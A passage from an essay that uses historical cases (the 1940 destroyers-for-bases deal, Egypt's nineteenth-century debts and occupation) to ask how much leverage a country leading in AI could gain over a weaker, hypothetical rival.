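In the summer of 1940, Britain was fighting Germany without France, which had surrendered in June. Britain was short of destroyers, small fast warships that could protect convoys from submarines. The United States was neutral and safe from invasion, had many shipyards, and could spare some old destroyers. According to *Destroyers-For-Bases Agreement*, Winston Churchill first asked for destroyers to replace ships lost off Norway. Franklin Roosevelt delayed, even though he had promised that spring to support Britain.

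On 2 September the two governments exchanged notes, which the Foreign Office published as *Exchange of Notes Regarding United States Destroyers and Naval and Air Facilities* (1940). Britain received 50 destroyers of about 1,200 tons, according to the American note (The American Presidency Project, 1940). The United States received 99-year leases for bases in eight British territories: Newfoundland, Bermuda, the Bahamas, Jamaica, St Lucia, Trinidad, Antigua and British Guiana.

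In his *Message to the Congress* (1940), Roosevelt described the first two as "gifts generously given and gladly received" and said he had exchanged the destroyers for the other six. The notes left out an important part of the bargain, Britain's pledge neither to surrender its fleet nor to sink it. The United States later supplied additional military equipment.

By Nozick's standard, Roosevelt was making an offer, not a threat, because Britain would have been no worse off than before if he had refused to help. He was like the trader in Zimmerman's example who happens to own the last penicillin but did not cause the shortage. McGregor might still have called the bargain coercive, because Britain could not get help elsewhere and Roosevelt took advantage of its danger.

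By Nash's rule, Germany's threat to Britain improved America's terms because it worsened Britain's outside option. But it worsened America's outside option too. If Britain fell and Germany captured its fleet, the Atlantic would no longer protect the United States. This gave Britain some leverage, and explains why Roosevelt wanted the pledge about the fleet. A third party's threat can therefore help a leader win concessions, but it helps less when the leader depends on its partner's survival. If a hostile neighbour threatened Velia, Norland could gain a naval base from Velia, but it might have to give a lot in return if the neighbour would attack Norland next.

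### Egypt's debts

Egypt's rulers began borrowing abroad to modernise a country that lacked the money to do so quickly. Within twenty years of the first state loan, foreign troops occupied it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1862 | Said Pasha takes out the first state loan, for £3.3 million |
| 1864–1873 | His successor, Ismail, takes out further loans, including £5.7 million, £11.9 million and £32 million |
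| 1875 | With debts of about £100 million, Ismail sells his Suez Canal shares to Britain for about £4 million |
| April 1876 | Ismail defaults |
| May 1876 | An international debt commission begins collecting money for creditors |
| June 1879 | The Ottoman sultan dismisses Ismail under European pressure |
| July 1880 | A new law limits the government to half of Egypt's revenue |
| 1882 | Britain bombards Alexandria and occupies the country |

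The individual loan figures come from a personal website, *Egyptian Debt*, so they are less certain than the dates. Egypt seems to have received less than £20 million of the £32 million it borrowed in 1873. If the interest rate was 7%, it owed £2.24 million a year in interest, or more than 11% of what it received. Lutsky (1969), in the Soviet account *Modern History of the Arab Countries*, calls the terms of Egypt's loans outrageous and describes how one financier, Herman Oppenheim, arranged most of the loans. But the lenders were also taking a real risk, as Egypt's default showed.

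Ismail spent much of the money on schools, a postal service, the army and other parts of a modern state, according to Country Studies. Egypt relied on cotton exports to pay for this, and cotton prices went up and down. At first, Egypt could have turned down loans and built more slowly. By 1875, it needed new money to repay old loans, and refusing a lender's terms could mean default. Velia's position would change similarly once its hospitals depended on Norland's AI.

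Egypt's debt commission started work on 2 May 1876 under French, Italian and Austrian leadership, according to *Bankruptcy and Financial Control in Egypt* (2024). Creditor governments had pressed Tunisia to accept a similar body in 1868. Britain and France then supervised Egypt's finances more directly. When Ismail, Egypt's ruler, resisted and refused to abdicate, they persuaded the sultan, his formal superior, to replace him with his son Tawfiq. The 1880 law fixed the main debt at £98.4 million and assigned half of Egypt's revenue to the commission.

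By then, creditors controlled much of the budget and had helped to remove a ruler without an invasion, but their control also provoked resistance that led to a British invasion. According to a textbook from Macmillan, Ismail's removal resulted in anti-European riots in Alexandria in 1882. Britain bombarded the city, defeated a revolt led by Colonel Arabi and occupied the country. Foreign bondholders kept receiving interest. Historians still disagree about whether Britain acted mainly to protect bondholders or to secure the route to India through the Suez Canal.

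Most countries that borrowed too much were not occupied. *Political Control and Military Conquest*, a chapter in a study of international control over government debt, treats Egypt, which was occupied, as an exception among the study's cases. A financially dependent government could lose control of its taxes and still remain independent. An AI supplier could likewise gain a say in how Velia ran its hospitals or tax offices without governing the country.

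### How long the concessions lasted

France ended the 1860 treaty in 1892 and returned to high tariffs, so Britain's gains lasted 32 years. Britain held Hong Kong until 1997, except during the Japanese occupation in the Second World War, and kept troops in Egypt until 1956. America left most of its leased bases decades before the leases were due to end in about 2040, because it no longer needed them.

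The concession Britain won by ordinary bargaining thus ended much sooner than those it secured by force. France could leave with a year's notice, which China and Egypt could not do. This right to leave also made the treaty less dangerous for France to sign. Velia would have much less to fear from Norland if it could leave the agreement on similar terms and rejoin its defence pact, though its former allies might not want it back.

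The weaker sides had mixed results. French cotton firms adopted machinery faster after 1860 than before, according to an older history that Becuwe and colleagues cite. China fell much further behind, and Maddison estimated its share of world output in 1952 at a twentieth. Wars and rebellions contributed heavily to that decline, so the treaty can't explain all of it. Most of the countries that overtook Britain were not ones it had won concessions from. The United States and Germany had their own industries and governments strong enough to protect them, which suggests that a leader can do well in individual bargains and still lose its lead to other countries.

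### The role of latent force

Force can affect a bargain without being used if both sides know it is available. In the French case, it was available to both. Gladstone later wrote that war would have been highly probable without the treaty, and the French ambassador in London gave the Emperor a similar warning. Fear of war encouraged both governments to agree, but it didn't obviously favour either.

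In the other cases, force was essential. China signed its treaty aboard a British warship, Britain needed destroyers because of German attacks, and European governments backed Egypt's creditors years before any troops landed. Only the French treaty comes close to showing what an economic lead can win from a country that is free to refuse, and France received a lot in return.

Four cases can't show how often bargaining depends on force, particularly since historians write more about wars and occupations than about ordinary contracts. They might have overlooked a lender that gained a little influence each year. But the cases do give a reason to doubt that Norland could win large, lasting concessions if Velia had a capable army, other suppliers and the right to cancel.

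### Where the comparison with AI fails

Britain's share of world output took 170 years to triple, and Egypt was occupied two decades after its first state loan. Governments had time to see what was happening, even if they responded badly. If AI speeds up growth as much as Davidson thinks possible, a rival might have only a few years to find another supplier or build an alliance.

AI models are also much easier to copy than factories were. A country that wanted a cotton industry needed machines, coal, trained workers and years of practice, whereas Velia could download an open model. Chips are more like nineteenth-century machinery in this respect.

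France could adjust to British competition because foreigners still wanted French silk and brandy. Velia would find it harder to adjust if Norland's AI and robots could eventually make close substitutes for everything Velia exported. By Ricardo's argument, the two countries would still have some reason to trade, but Norland might care very little whether they did.

Norland could also enforce a bargain by switching off a hospital's software from its own offices. Egypt's creditors had no equivalent, because Egypt kept its schools and post offices when it stopped paying for them. They needed their governments, and eventually the British army, to protect their interests. An AI supplier may therefore need much less force behind it than a nineteenth-century lender did, although Norland would still be making a threat if it told Velia's ministers that it would switch the software off.
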